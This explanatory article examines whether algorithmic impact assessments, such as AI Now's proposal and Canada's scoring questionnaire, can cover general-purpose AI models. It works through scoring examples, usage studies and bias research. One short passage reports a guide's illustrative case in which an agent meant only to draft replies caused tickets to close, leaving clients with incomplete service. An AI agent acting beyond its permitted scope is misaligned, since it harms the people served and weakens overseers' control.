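# Whether algorithmic impact assessments can be extended to general-purpose AI models

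## What an algorithmic impact assessment is and what it assumes

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a documented inquiry into how an algorithmic system is likely to affect people, linked to someone who is accountable for those effects. The method developed around systems with a single known use, and whether it can be extended to AI models without one is an open question in AI governance.

A task-specific system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, makes one kind of prediction or decision. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose models, which can draft a letter, write software or summarise a medical file. A deployment is the use of a system by a particular organisation, for a particular purpose, on particular people, as when a city housing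 office uses a language model to sort its tenants' complaints. The organisation that trains and releases a model is its developer, and an organisation that puts it to use, like the housing office, is a deployer. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list its future deployments, whereas an organisation that buys the ranking program knows roughly what its deployment will be.

### AI Now's proposal

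The legal scholar Andrew Selbst suggested impact statements for predictive policing software in 2017. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the social consequences of AI, set out a fuller procedure for public agencies. These agencies had begun to use software to score defendants, evaluate teachers and direct police patrols, and they seldom had to tell the public. One of the paper's cases is New Orleans, where the data analysis company Palantir gave the police its platform free of charge. This made the system less visible to the city council than if the city had bought it. After journalists uncovered the arrangement in 2018, the mayor's office let the contract lapse.

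Under the proposal, an agency must take several steps before it acquires a system, whether by purchase, gift or grant. It first publishes its own definition of an "automated decision system", so the public can object if the definition omits something important. It then discloses the purpose, reach, internal rules and timetable of every system it uses or plans to use. Next, it carries out a self-assessment, in which it looks for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities concerned, consults those communities, and explains how it would address any problems it finds. It also publishes a plan for giving outside researchers access to the system soon after launch, for example within six months.

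For many systems, the researchers would not need the source code, only inputs, outputs and simple information about the algorithm, though agencies would often have to hand over training data or records of past decisions. Reisman and colleagues want this access because explaining decisions one at a time can miss the harm. For example, an explanation of a single police stop in New York would not have revealed that more than 80% of the people stopped under the city's stop-and-frisk policy were Black or Latino men.

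Once the documents are published, the public comments on them. Anyone who thinks the agency has concealed a system, assessed it badly or accepted a vendor's overly broad claim of trade secrecy can then bring a due-process challenge before an oversight body or in court. Reisman and colleagues added this step because they feared that agencies would otherwise treat the assessment as a formality. The agency renews the assessment on a schedule, perhaps every two years, with new comments and challenges, though a light update is enough if neither the system nor its deployment context has changed much.

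Much of this comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to assess how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" and to report their findings in an environmental impact statement. Reisman and colleagues took from that model the timing (before the agency commits itself), the public comment, and the hope that agencies will learn from writing the assessments. They claim only that the statements have made federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values, and they record a failure in Corpus Christi, Texas. The Federal Highway Administration's assessors failed to foresee that a new highway would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood there, and residents won a multi-million-dollar settlement from the agency. Canada's government adopted a mandatory AIA in 2019, in the form of a questionnaire.

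### The spell-checker

A duty to assess automated systems needs a definition of which systems it covers. Too broad a definition would include trivial tools. Reisman and colleagues give the example of a public servant who spell-checks her notes from a meeting at which officials made key decisions. Her agency should not have to assess the spell-checker. Too narrow a definition would be worse, since it could exempt systems that assign children to schools or allocate housing. The paper's sample definitions avoid both errors by naming a purpose. An education agency's might cover tools that evaluate an individual teacher's performance, and a criminal justice agency's might cover tools that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending.

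Microsoft and Google have put general-purpose models inside their word processors. With one of these, the same official can ask for a summary of the meeting, which is still close to clerical work. She can also paste in forty housing applications and ask which families have the greatest need. Ranking the families is the sort of use that AI Now wanted agencies to disclose, but it requires no new purchase because the software and licence are the same for both tasks.

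The 2018 wording partly handles this case. Because its sample definitions depend on what people use a tool for, a housing agency's definition would cover the ranking whatever the vendor called the product. Reisman and colleagues also tell agencies to revisit their definitions when old systems find new applications, and to treat the people around the software as part of the system. But an agency makes its disclosures before it acquires the product, when it thinks of the product as a word processor. It can try to guess everything its staff might ask of the model, or it can exempt the product as office equipment. If it exempts the product, an employee may start using it to rank families months later, with no purchase to trigger a review. The agency can therefore still use the spell-checker distinction to classify uses, but no longer to classify products.

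### Impacts, harms and the forum

Three years after AI Now described its procedure, Data & Society published *Assembling Accountability* (June 2021), by the social scientists Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Ranjit Singh, Madeleine Clare Elish and Jacob Metcalf. The report examines what any impact assessment needs in order to make somebody answerable. It compares the assessments that governments and companies already make of budgets, the environment, human rights, data protection and privacy.

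An algorithmic impact assessment distinguishes impacts from harms. A harm is the adverse consequence that a person or community experiences, and an impact is the measurable stand-in for it that the assessment records, usually as a difference from what would happen without the system. In a hiring tool, unequal error rates for men and women are an impact, and unfair exclusion from the job is the harm. An assessor who looks only for errors will also miss part of the harm, because a system can do damage while working as its makers intended. A false match by a facial recognition system can put an innocent person in jail, but accurate matches can also frighten people away from a demonstration, which an accuracy test won't detect.

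The impacts that an assessment measures can differ greatly from the harms that people suffer. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score to help child-welfare staff decide which reports of abuse to investigate. The score predicts whether someone will refer the child to the county again and whether the county will place the child in foster care, which are institutional actions rather than abuse itself. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues warn that an assessor who accepts such measures as neutral will pile one proxy on another. They trace this problem to a mismatch between harms, which depend on the circumstances of the people who suffer them, and the standard metrics that institutions want to apply everywhere. The developer of a general-purpose model can compute standard metrics without knowing who will use it, but whether a bad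 result on those metrics leads to harm depends on the circumstances of each deployment.

Data & Society's report draws on the political sociology of accountability to explain who decides which harms are measured. It uses Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. The report argues that impacts and accountability develop together. Until somebody is responsible for an effect, no institution has reason to isolate it and trace it to a cause, and until the parties agree on a measure, the forum has nothing definite to judge. For example, an environmental impact assessment can cover sediment in a river, heavier traffic and damage to an archaeological site. These effects have little in common scientifically, but they appear in the same document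 because the law makes a developer answer for all of them to the same agency.

Metcalf and colleagues describe a problem they call the assessor's regress. Assessors conduct an AIA to detect a system's harms, but to know whether the AIA was adequate, they must check that it detected those harms, which requires another AIA. Metcalf and colleagues argue that only a legitimate forum with the authority to declare the list of harms complete enough can break the circle. The Allegheny score, a single tool with one use in one county, went through a fairness audit, an ethical review and an independent study by the writer Virginia Eubanks, and Data & Society found that the results often conflicted.

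### Ten components and a gas field

Data & Society breaks every assessment regime down into ten components and illustrates them with a project in Wyoming. In 2014, Anadarko Petroleum wanted to build dozens of coalbed methane wells across 1,840 acres of the federal land it leased in the north-east of the state.

| Component | What it settles | The Wyoming wells |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Why the process binds anyone | National Environmental Policy Act and related rules |
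| Actor and forum | Who answers to whom | Anadarko answers to the federal Bureau of Land Management |
| Catalysing event | What sets off the assessment | A plan to build on federal land |
| Time frame | Before or after the project | Before the Bureau decides on a permit |
| Public access | Who can read the results | Anyone; the Bureau released the document |
| Public consultation | Who can contribute | Anyone, during a comment period |
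| Method | How assessors reach findings | Field surveys, past research, grading by severity |
| Assessors | Who does the work | Big Horn Environmental Consultants, whom Anadarko hired |
| Impacts | What they measure | Changes to environmental resources such as soil and water |
| Harms and redress | What happens about the damage | Mitigation where possible; a record of permanent effects |

Much of this depended on the project having a fixed site and plan. The consultants could send people to the site to record its air, soil and water, its vulnerable species and its historic remains before drilling began. They had Anadarko's engineering plans and several decades of research on how land responds to gas extraction. They could compare the full plan with a smaller one that the company also supplied, and with no construction at all. The permitting body could have refused the permit, but issued it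 after weighing energy production against conservation. The case illustrates an unusually complete procedure, but Data & Society give no evidence on whether the wells did less damage because of the assessment.

### How assessments fail

Each component can fail in its own ways, and several of the failures that Data & Society catalogue bear directly on general-purpose models. One is premature assessment, which takes place before the makers have settled important aspects of the system. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes the evidence available to an assessor before deployment: earlier uses, tests in controlled settings, and records of how the system was developed. Only after deployment can assessors observe the system in the field and interview the people who live with it, which may reveal effects that nobody was equipped to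 predict. With a hiring tool, the assessor can avoid a premature assessment by waiting until the design is stable. An assessment of a general-purpose model would still be premature in one respect even after the developer had finished the model, because other organisations would not yet have decided what to use it for.

The counterfactual is also a problem. An impact is the difference a project makes, so the assessor has to imagine the world without it. Metcalf and colleagues admit that this makes the work as much a thought experiment as an empirical one. Data & Society add that the exercise tends to favour the project, since its promised benefits look definite and the alternative looks vague. For a single deployment, the comparison is at least easy to state. Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, two ethicists who reviewed the Allegheny score, compared it with the available alternatives, including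 staff carrying on with no score. The comparison is harder to state for the release of a language model, whose uses have nothing in common. Without the model, a housing office would sort complaints by hand and a student would write the essay. An assessor could compare the model with its predecessor, or with the rival that people would use instead, but that would leave out every harm that both models cause.

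An organisation can also act as both actor and forum. In 2018 Facebook hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, after more than half a million Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. The consultants interviewed about 60 people and reported on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression, but never used the word "refugee". Facebook published the report voluntarily, and no outside body could make it act on the findings. AI Now's scheme also starts with a self-assessment, but the public, outside researchers and the courts can contest it. A developer that tests its own model and publishes the scores is in Facebook's position unless somebody else can demand changes. Data & Society grant that voluntary audits and disclosures have important effects, but deny that they amount to accountability.

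### What both reports take as given

Moss and colleagues (2021) declined to recommend any one arrangement of the ten components. They wrote that there will never be a single process "that works for every application or every domain", because governing bodies, systems and the communities concerned differ. This is a reason to doubt that one assessment, made at release, could replace the assessment of every later deployment. The model itself could still have a separate kind of assessment, with its own actor, forum and methods.

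Neither report is about general-purpose models. Reisman and colleagues wrote about decision systems in public agencies, and Data & Society's cases are facial recognition, hiring tools and risk scores. Both reports appeared before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Watkins and colleagues come nearest to the problem when they discuss credit scores. They observe that landlords now use lenders' scores to judge applicants and insurers use them to set premiums, which they call "off-label use", and they ask how an assessor could draw a boundary around effects that spread in this way. They add that one company may build a component, a second use it and a third buy the result, leaving it unclear who is responsible. Still, a credit score began with one purpose, so people can describe the later uses as departures from it.

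Both reports assume that a system's purpose is known. AI Now would have agencies publish the purpose of every system, and Data & Society would use a system's "specified purpose" to help decide whether it needs an assessment at all, which would exempt a routine for alphabetising lists but not a tool that decides who gets a job. Both assume that someone can identify the people at risk early enough to consult them, and Data & Society would sometimes pay those people for their time. Both assume that an operator is answerable for the system, which for AI Now is the public agency, even when a vendor built the software. Both also assume that there is a decision point, such as signing a contract or granting a permit, when somebody can still refuse.

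## Canada's scoring questionnaire and what it does with a general-purpose model

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) and publish the results before they put an automated system into service. The AIA is a questionnaire that produces a score. The score places the system in one of four levels, which determines the safeguards the department must adopt. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that the Secretariat supports, oversees federal administration and can penalise departments that don't comply, so on paper it is a forum as well as a rule-maker.

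The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. An administrative decision is one made under legal powers that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to pay a benefit or admit a traveller. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, about 97 federal institutions must comply. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of its founding statute. The Canadian Armed Forces are also exempt, but the Department of National Defence is not. The directive places no duties on provinces, cities or private companies, so the developer of a model that a department uses takes on such duties only if the department writes them into the contract.

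A department answers the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when the answers can still change the project, and again before production, to check that they match the system its team built. It publishes the final version in English and French on the government's open data portal. It must then review the assessment on a schedule and update it whenever the system's functions or scope change.

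The government last revised the directive in June 2025. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make systems that predate the revision comply with it, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*. The directive doesn't apply to systems from before April 2020 unless a department significantly modifies them.

### How the score works

The October 2025 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, together worth up to 169 points. The examples in the last column below come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), which contains the revised wording.

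| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Example of what a department must state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Whether the programme serves disadvantaged groups |
| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed the system and who configured it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether the process is hard to explain |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Whether the decision concerns health, employment, policing and so on |
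| Impact | 20 | 52 | How far the decision could affect people's rights, and for how long |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Whether the system takes in personal information |

The decision, impact and data areas account for 115 of the 169 points, or 68%. Most of the questions in those areas can't be answered until somebody has decided what the system is for.

Another 41 questions, worth up to 75 points, cover mitigation, including whom the department consulted, how it checks its data and how people can appeal. A department that earns at least 60 of these points (80%) gets a 15% cut in its risk score, with no reduction for a lower total. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Level I is up to 25%, Level II is 26% to 50%, Level III is 51% to 75%, and Level IV is above 75%.

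The boundary between Levels II and III matters most to the people whose cases the system handles. Under the 2023 text of the directive, a system at Level I or II may issue decisions with no human directly involved, but at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. A Level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior civil servant, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board.

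### One model, scored twice

The Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This makes little difference for a payment system with one or two gaps in its paperwork, but it would decide the result for a general-purpose model with no stated use.

Suppose a department scored such a model on its own and had to treat every question about decision, impact and data as unknown. If the model received the maximum risk score in the other three areas, it would get 54 points, or 32% of the total, which is Level II.

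The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the lowest option is not always worth zero. The 2025 text lists the questions without their points, but Public Services and Procurement Canada's 2024 *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for a pay assistant shows the points beside each answer. "Little to no impact" on a person's rights scored 1, and "moderate impact" on health scored 2. The table below uses those weights, on the assumption that each further step up a scale adds one point. It compares the model with no stated use to the same model used to summarise benefit claimants' files for the officer who decides their claims. Questions with no known weight count as zero in both columns.

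| Hypothetical scoring | Use unknown | Summarising claimants' files |
|---|---|---|
| Project, system and algorithm, at their maximum | 54 | 54 |
| The system assists an officer | 2 | 2 |
| Its assessments require judgement | 0 | 4 |
| Reversibility and duration of the effects | 2 | 5 |
| Effects on rights, dignity, health, income and the environment | 5 | 12 |
| Personal information, in decisions about the same people | 0 | 6 |
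| Security classification of the data | 0 | 3 |
| Several data sources, and links to other IT systems | 0 | 8 |
| Who controls the data and who collected it | 3 | 6 |
| **Total out of 169** | **66 (39%)** | **100 (59%)** |
| **Level** | **II** | **III** |

The exact figures depend on the borrowed weights, but the gap does not depend on them much. The first column would need about 19 more points to reach Level III. The model is the same in both columns, and the difference comes entirely from what the department knows about its use. Summarising files is far from the most dangerous use of the model a department could make, so the first column's lower score reflects missing information rather than lower risk.

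If the department in the second column earned its 15% reduction for mitigation, its score would drop from 100 to 85. That is 50.3%, which falls between the published end of Level II and the published start of Level III. The tool's rounding could then determine whether a human had to make the final decision on each claim.

### The use as the unit of assessment

The directive applies to a system's use in a decision, so Canadian departments do not have to produce anything like the first column. In the scope guide's examples, a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers is in scope, but one that directs clients to government websites is not. A summary of a client's information is in scope when officers rely on it to determine eligibility. Using generative AI to summarize an unclassified news article for circulation within a team is out of scope, as is drafting documents. One language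 model could do all of these jobs, but only some would need an AIA.

Under this approach, if the official who ranks housing applications with an AI word processor worked for a federal department, the ranking would be in scope but her drafting would not. The guide also counts it as a modification when a department starts using a system to deliver a different service, which requires a new or updated AIA.

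A writing assistant that staff use only for drafts will have no AIA to update, so an employee or manager still has to notice when staff start using it in making decisions. Some departments may not even have bought the tool. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) advises departments that lack the capacity for larger projects to experiment with free and low-cost tools, including online generative AI. It also tells them to read the directive before they adopt AI, and it makes the degree of consultation depend on the tool or use.

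Agents make that moment harder to spot because they carry out tasks as well as produce text. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* tells departments to start with a "narrow, well-defined use case" and determine whether the directive applies to it. It then tells them to limit the agent's data access, tools and actions, and to reassess the risks if any of these change. In effect, these limits make a general-purpose model more like a task-specific system.

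In one of the guide's illustrative cases, an agent was meant only to draft replies to the public. The ticketing system automatically marked cases as closed after certain replies, so some clients received incomplete service during a busy period. The guide's remedy is a draft-only mode with a short list of permitted actions and an automatic pause if the agent tries anything else. An assessor who examined only the model would have missed this failure, because it arose from the connection to the ticketing software.

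The guide also warns of "automation drift", in which employees gradually come to treat an agent's summaries or rankings as decisions. Permissions cannot prevent this. A department that reports partial automation in the questionnaire is reporting that an officer makes the decisions. If officers stop checking the summaries, that answer becomes false even though the software hasn't changed.

### An assistant for the pay backlog

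The pay assistant shows how a department fills in the form for a system that generates text. Public Services and Procurement Canada runs pay for federal employees, and problems with its Phoenix pay system left a large backlog of cases. In April 2024 the department published an AIA for a prototype that reads an employee's case, compares it with approved procedures and writes a summary with recommendations for a compensation agent. The summary might advise when union dues should begin for an employee who started mid-month. The agent checks the summary and decides what to do.

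The assessment gave a risk score of 54 and a mitigation score of 37, which was high enough to reduce the risk score by 15% to 46, at Level II. The 54 is not comparable with the hypothetical scores above, since the 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had only 51 risk questions. At least 25 of the 54 points came from questions about data, because the assistant would handle personal information, draw on several sources and connect to other IT systems. The answers about the algorithm added no points. The department stated that the algorithm was neither a trade secret nor difficult to explain, and it did not identify an underlying model in those answers. Both statements would be hard to defend if a commercial language model produced the summaries.

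Because the use was narrow, the department could answer most of the questions in specific terms. The prototype handled only temporary promotion cases more than 365 days old. Approved procedures set the standard for its advice, and agents could amend a wrong transaction. The department could also report an early result, an average reduction of 22% in the time agents spent on each case. Someone assessing the model before the department had chosen a use for it would have had none of this information.

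Some of the answers are still weak. The department gave the assistant 2 points for a moderate impact on health and well-being, explaining that agents would have less repetitive work and less stress, so the form counted a benefit as risk. For economic interests it chose "little to no impact", and its explanation covered efficiency and cost savings but barely mentioned the people whose pay might be wrong. The first error raises the score and the second lowers it, so the total looks more precise than the judgements behind it.

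Officers can also check some outputs much more easily than others. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system in employment insurance describe random manual checks on claims where staff expect no change in benefit. The checker has a definite prediction to confirm or reject. A written summary is harder to check because every sentence can be accurate while the summary still omits a crucial fact, which the agent would find only by going back to the file.

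The department did produce a second version of the pay assistant's assessment in August 2024, when testing moved from synthetic data to production data (Government of Canada, 2024). In March 2026 it published an assessment for a related tool, the Compensation Virtual Assistant, as it prepared to put that tool into production. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) describes a tool that searches collective agreements and pay policies in response to advisers' questions, then writes a summary with links to the original documents. The links should make omissions easier to catch if advisers follow them.

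### Who checks the answers

The department that wants the system also fills in the form, often by ticking yes or no. The Secretariat has added some checks. Departments must be ready to produce evidence for their answers on request, and many questions in the 2025 wording have a box for an explanation. The Government of Canada's draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) also proposed that the senior official responsible for the programme approve each assessment before publication, that outside experts review the AIA as well as the system, and that the department send the Secretariat a summary of how its use of the system was fair and effective. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reports that the officials responsible for the tool call it a work in progress.

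Expert review is the most independent of these checks, but the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires it only from Level II upwards. The department's own answers determine the level, so if it understates the risks enough to be placed in Level I, no expert has to review those answers.

Departments also make the first decision about whether they need to complete an AIA at all. National Defence once decided that an AI hiring tool didn't need one. The rules at the time left some room for that view, since the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) later expanded the scope to include internal services such as hiring. The present guide leaves little room for it, because it names National Defence as a department that must comply and lists software that screens résumés to choose candidates for interview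 among the systems in scope. The Treasury Board Secretariat has since assessed a hiring tool of its own, a pilot of the recruitment software Knockri, and released the results on the Open Government Portal in February 2024. The 2023 amendments closed a gap in the written scope, but departments still make the first decision about whether a new use falls within it.

There is little experimental evidence on whether filling in such forms helps people foresee harm. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), Nari Johnson and Hoda Heidari ran a classroom exercise with 38 university students. The students took roles such as product manager or machine-learning scientist, and each team completed one of three existing impact assessments for one of two imagined generative AI systems. Questionnaires before and after gave preliminary evidence that the exercise changed how the students saw the systems'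 risks and the responsibility of AI experts for dealing with them. The students also doubted that the forms would do much to foresee or prevent harm. Because the systems were imagined, Johnson and Heidari could not check the students' predictions against real outcomes.

A department that builds on somebody else's model may also lack the information to complete the form, however carefully it fills it in. It must state whether the training data represent its clients and whether they contain biases that could lead to discrimination. A department that trained a small model on its own claims records can investigate this, but one that rents access to a commercial language model usually has to rely on the developer. The form lets it answer "unsure" and explain why. The 2023 text of the directive does give the government rights against suppliers of proprietary software, including the right to test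 a system for an audit or court case and to bring in outside auditors. It also requires suppliers to deliver every released version of their software to the department for safekeeping. That is feasible for a program on the department's own servers, but the developer of a hosted model may refuse to hand it over.

*AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the AI governance and safety group AIGS Canada, recommends continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases, with safeguards comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose and setting. Missing evidence weakens a safety case, so the requirement would reverse the effect of the questionnaire's rule on unknown answers, under which a missing answer lowers the risk score. But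 because a safety case needs a stated purpose, a developer releasing a general-purpose model would have to choose which purposes to cover.

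## The argument that a model without a fixed use cannot be assessed, and the replies

Under the Canadian questionnaire, the risk level of a general-purpose model depends on what the department knows about its use. Sceptics go further and conclude from this dependence that a model-level assessment, which examines the model before anyone has chosen a deployment, cannot serve as an AIA. Their argument has four steps.

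1. An impact is a change in a particular setting, compared with what would have happened there without the system.
2. Developers release general-purpose models before anyone knows the settings in which people will use them.
3. Measurements of a model on its own are a poor guide to its effects in a setting.
4. A model-level assessment therefore cannot deliver what an AIA promises, which is an account of the likely effects on people, for which somebody must answer.

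### Why the usual tests stop working

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make this argument most fully in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They discuss AI regulation in general and treat impact assessments as one tool among several.

They begin with how developers test a task-specific system. Suppose a bank wants a program that predicts which borrowers will default. The developer trains it on past loans but holds some back, then compares the program's predictions for those loans with what the borrowers did. Such a test has a clear target, because the program exists to predict defaults, and a proper scope, because the program will only receive loan applications. It is also reproducible, since a second evaluator with the same loans and the same metric should get the same result.

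General-purpose models lack all three properties. Developers first train a language model to predict missing words or the next word, but hardly anyone wants it for that, so evaluators must choose another target, such as reasoning or bias. They usually measure that target with sets of short questions that don't much resemble the work people give the model. The scope is open because users can type anything.

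The loss of reproducibility is less obvious, because two evaluators can still put the same questions to the same version of a model and compare scores. But organisations adapt models with prompts (written instructions) or fine-tuning (further training on chosen data), and Wang and colleagues point out that a model can then behave very differently on what seems to be the same task, so a result for the unadapted model may not hold for the products that contain it.

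The uses also raise unrelated concerns. When a company screens job applicants with a language model, the main worry is discrimination. When the model is used to write children's stories, the main worries are unsuitable content and authors' rights. A lawyer who drafts documents with it risks invented facts and leaks of client information, and a programmer risks security flaws. Older tools for hiring, lending and tenant screening all helped make decisions about people, so one set of rules on fairness and explanation could cover them. Wang and colleagues argue that the uses of a general-purpose model tend to share only technical features, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. They call rules based on those features "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

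They make three recommendations. Regulators should generally target uses and consequences, because companies can design around a technical definition. For example, when EU law restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which may carry comparable or greater risks. Regulators should use technical measures, such as computing thresholds, only when a rule about use would be impractical, the benefits exceed the costs, and the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. Regulators should also examine the whole chain of events that leads to a harm, including the parts that involve no AI. Somebody who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials and a laboratory, so governments can screen purchases of the materials.

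Wang and colleagues thus allow for some checks before release, since a rule about use could come too late to prevent a catastrophe. They also hold that developers should remain responsible for downstream harms, because developers control the core of the system. They object to treating a test of the model on its own as evidence of how it will affect people. They therefore criticise California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to assess a model's capacity for critical harm before release, when they could not observe how people and organisations would use it.

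### Harms outside any single deployment

Every impact occurs in a particular setting, but people can suffer harm in settings where nobody is using the model. Developers may scrape photographs of people who never consented, or pay workers to read and label disturbing text. Training also consumes energy, and *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes the uneven distribution of AI's energy use and carbon emissions among its effects on society. An assessor can study many of these harms before release with fairly conventional methods. For example, a developer knows where its data centre is, just as Anadarko knew where it wanted to drill in Wyoming.

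In April 2023, the AI Now Institute used harms of this kind to argue that the EU should not exempt general-purpose models from its AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft attached its main duties to high-risk uses, which effectively exempted the developer of a model with no fixed use. AI Now's researchers and colleagues elsewhere made their case in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023), which more than 50 others also signed. They argued that many risks come from data and design choices that only the developer controls. For example, a model can memorise phone numbers, addresses and medical documents and reproduce them in any product built on it. The companies that build these products usually cannot inspect the training data, and many have far fewer resources than the developer.

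The group also opposed a proposal from EU member states that would have exempted developers from their duties if they ruled out high-risk uses in the instructions, unless they had reason to expect misuse. It compared such disclaimers to online privacy notices, which seldom inform anyone. But its claim that product makers cannot effectively reduce these risks is too sweeping. A product maker can block phone numbers from appearing in a chatbot's answers, although only the developer can remove them from the training data.

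Other harms appear only when many deployments share one model. Suppose five employers each use a different screening model, and each model wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, all five will reject about one in 3,000 qualified applicants. If the employers all use one model with the same errors everywhere, all five will reject one in five. Each employer's own AIA would show the same 20% error rate in both situations, so none would reveal the problem. Real products would fall in between, because employers write different prompts and collect different information. Raman and colleagues place cumulative effects like this at the level of society, above the individual model or product, and someone has to look across deployments to find them.

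### What developers can learn from earlier models

Before releasing a model, a developer can study how people used the previous one, which is one kind of evidence that Watkins and colleagues describe. Wang and colleagues themselves named four common uses and the risks of each.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) tracks the use of ChatGPT's consumer service from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The study analysed 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Automated classifiers sorted them by topic, and nearly 80% were about practical guidance, information seeking or writing. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%.

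These figures could help a developer decide what to test, but the categories are too broad to show who might come to harm. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in another paper called *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their histories, and collected 202,590 conversations. They sorted the conversations into OpenAI's 24 categories, then ran a program that grouped them without a fixed list. The groups revealed uses that the categories had hidden, including health questions in India and Brazil, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's "Practical Guidance" category does not distinguish a question about symptoms from one about religious practice, though bad advice about symptoms could delay medical treatment. The participants all did paid online micro-work and two thirds were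 men, so the results do not describe whole countries.

Much commercial use is also missing. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the company's figures to September 2026 but excludes enterprise accounts and its coding product, Codex. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) acknowledges that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture" how people use AI, because in many sessions an agent now carries out long tasks. The median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of messages between the user and Claude, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has a single human prompt. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot observe what people do with the copies they download.

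Even a complete record of conversations would show only what users and the model wrote. If the housing official pasted in forty applications and asked for a ranking, a classifier might label this as a work task that produced a document. The record would not show whether she followed the ranking or what happened to the families. Developers therefore seldom know whom future uses will affect, although they know more about those uses than sceptics assume. Data on an earlier model also cannot reveal uses that only a more capable model makes possible.

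### Whether tests of a model predict its effects

Some defects pass predictably from a model into products. Raman and colleagues give the example of speech recognition systems, which make more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer can measure this gap before release, and products that transcribe speech, including any used for court records, are likely to inherit it. Whether the errors change a court's judgment depends on whether someone checks the transcript against the recording.

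The evidence on social bias in language models is more divided. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight current models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. In one test, a model received only a surname and divided 100 points among possible backgrounds, such as more and less prestigious universities. In another, it scored candidates for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid, using profiles that were identical except for the name.

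Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more points for high status than common ones, yet it scored candidates with elite and common surnames almost the same. Llama 4 Maverick gave elite surnames 7 more points, but it was the only model with a statistically detectable preference for elite candidates, and that preference was very small. Across the eight models, the correlation between how strongly a model associated elite surnames with status and how biased its decisions were was 0.20 (p = 0.63). Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, although a finer comparison of ten pairs of surnames in each model gave a correlation of 0.07.

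*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in four older open models. The researchers, most of them at Apple, used sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, such as "he" or "she", and measured how much the pronoun's gender changed each model's choice of occupation. They measured this first from the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations, then from its answers to multiple-choice questions. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. The probabilities were a weaker guide to the size of the bias. With multiple-choice questions, the average gap between male and female pronouns fell from 22 to 10 percentage points in Llama 3 70B, but only from 29 to 28 points in Falcon 40B.

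Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences both times, so their first test closely resembled the second, whereas Abdullah X compared two quite different tasks. How much other information the model had may also explain part of the difference. When Llama 3 8B answered direct questions, the gap was 49 points on sentences whose grammar left the answer open and 7 points on sentences whose grammar settled it. Abdullah X's profiles contained four kinds of relevant evidence, so the models had less reason to rely on a surname. In practice, the deployer decides how much evidence to supply, and the developer doesn't know this at release. Neither study observed a real employer or landlord.

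The way a deployer adapts the model may also matter. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that some earlier studies of fine-tuned models found weak or negligible correlations, while some studies of prompting found stronger ones. A good score can also be misleading. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) cites experiments by Bai and colleagues in which models that passed standard bias tests still associated race with criminality on indirect tests, with measurable effects on later decisions.

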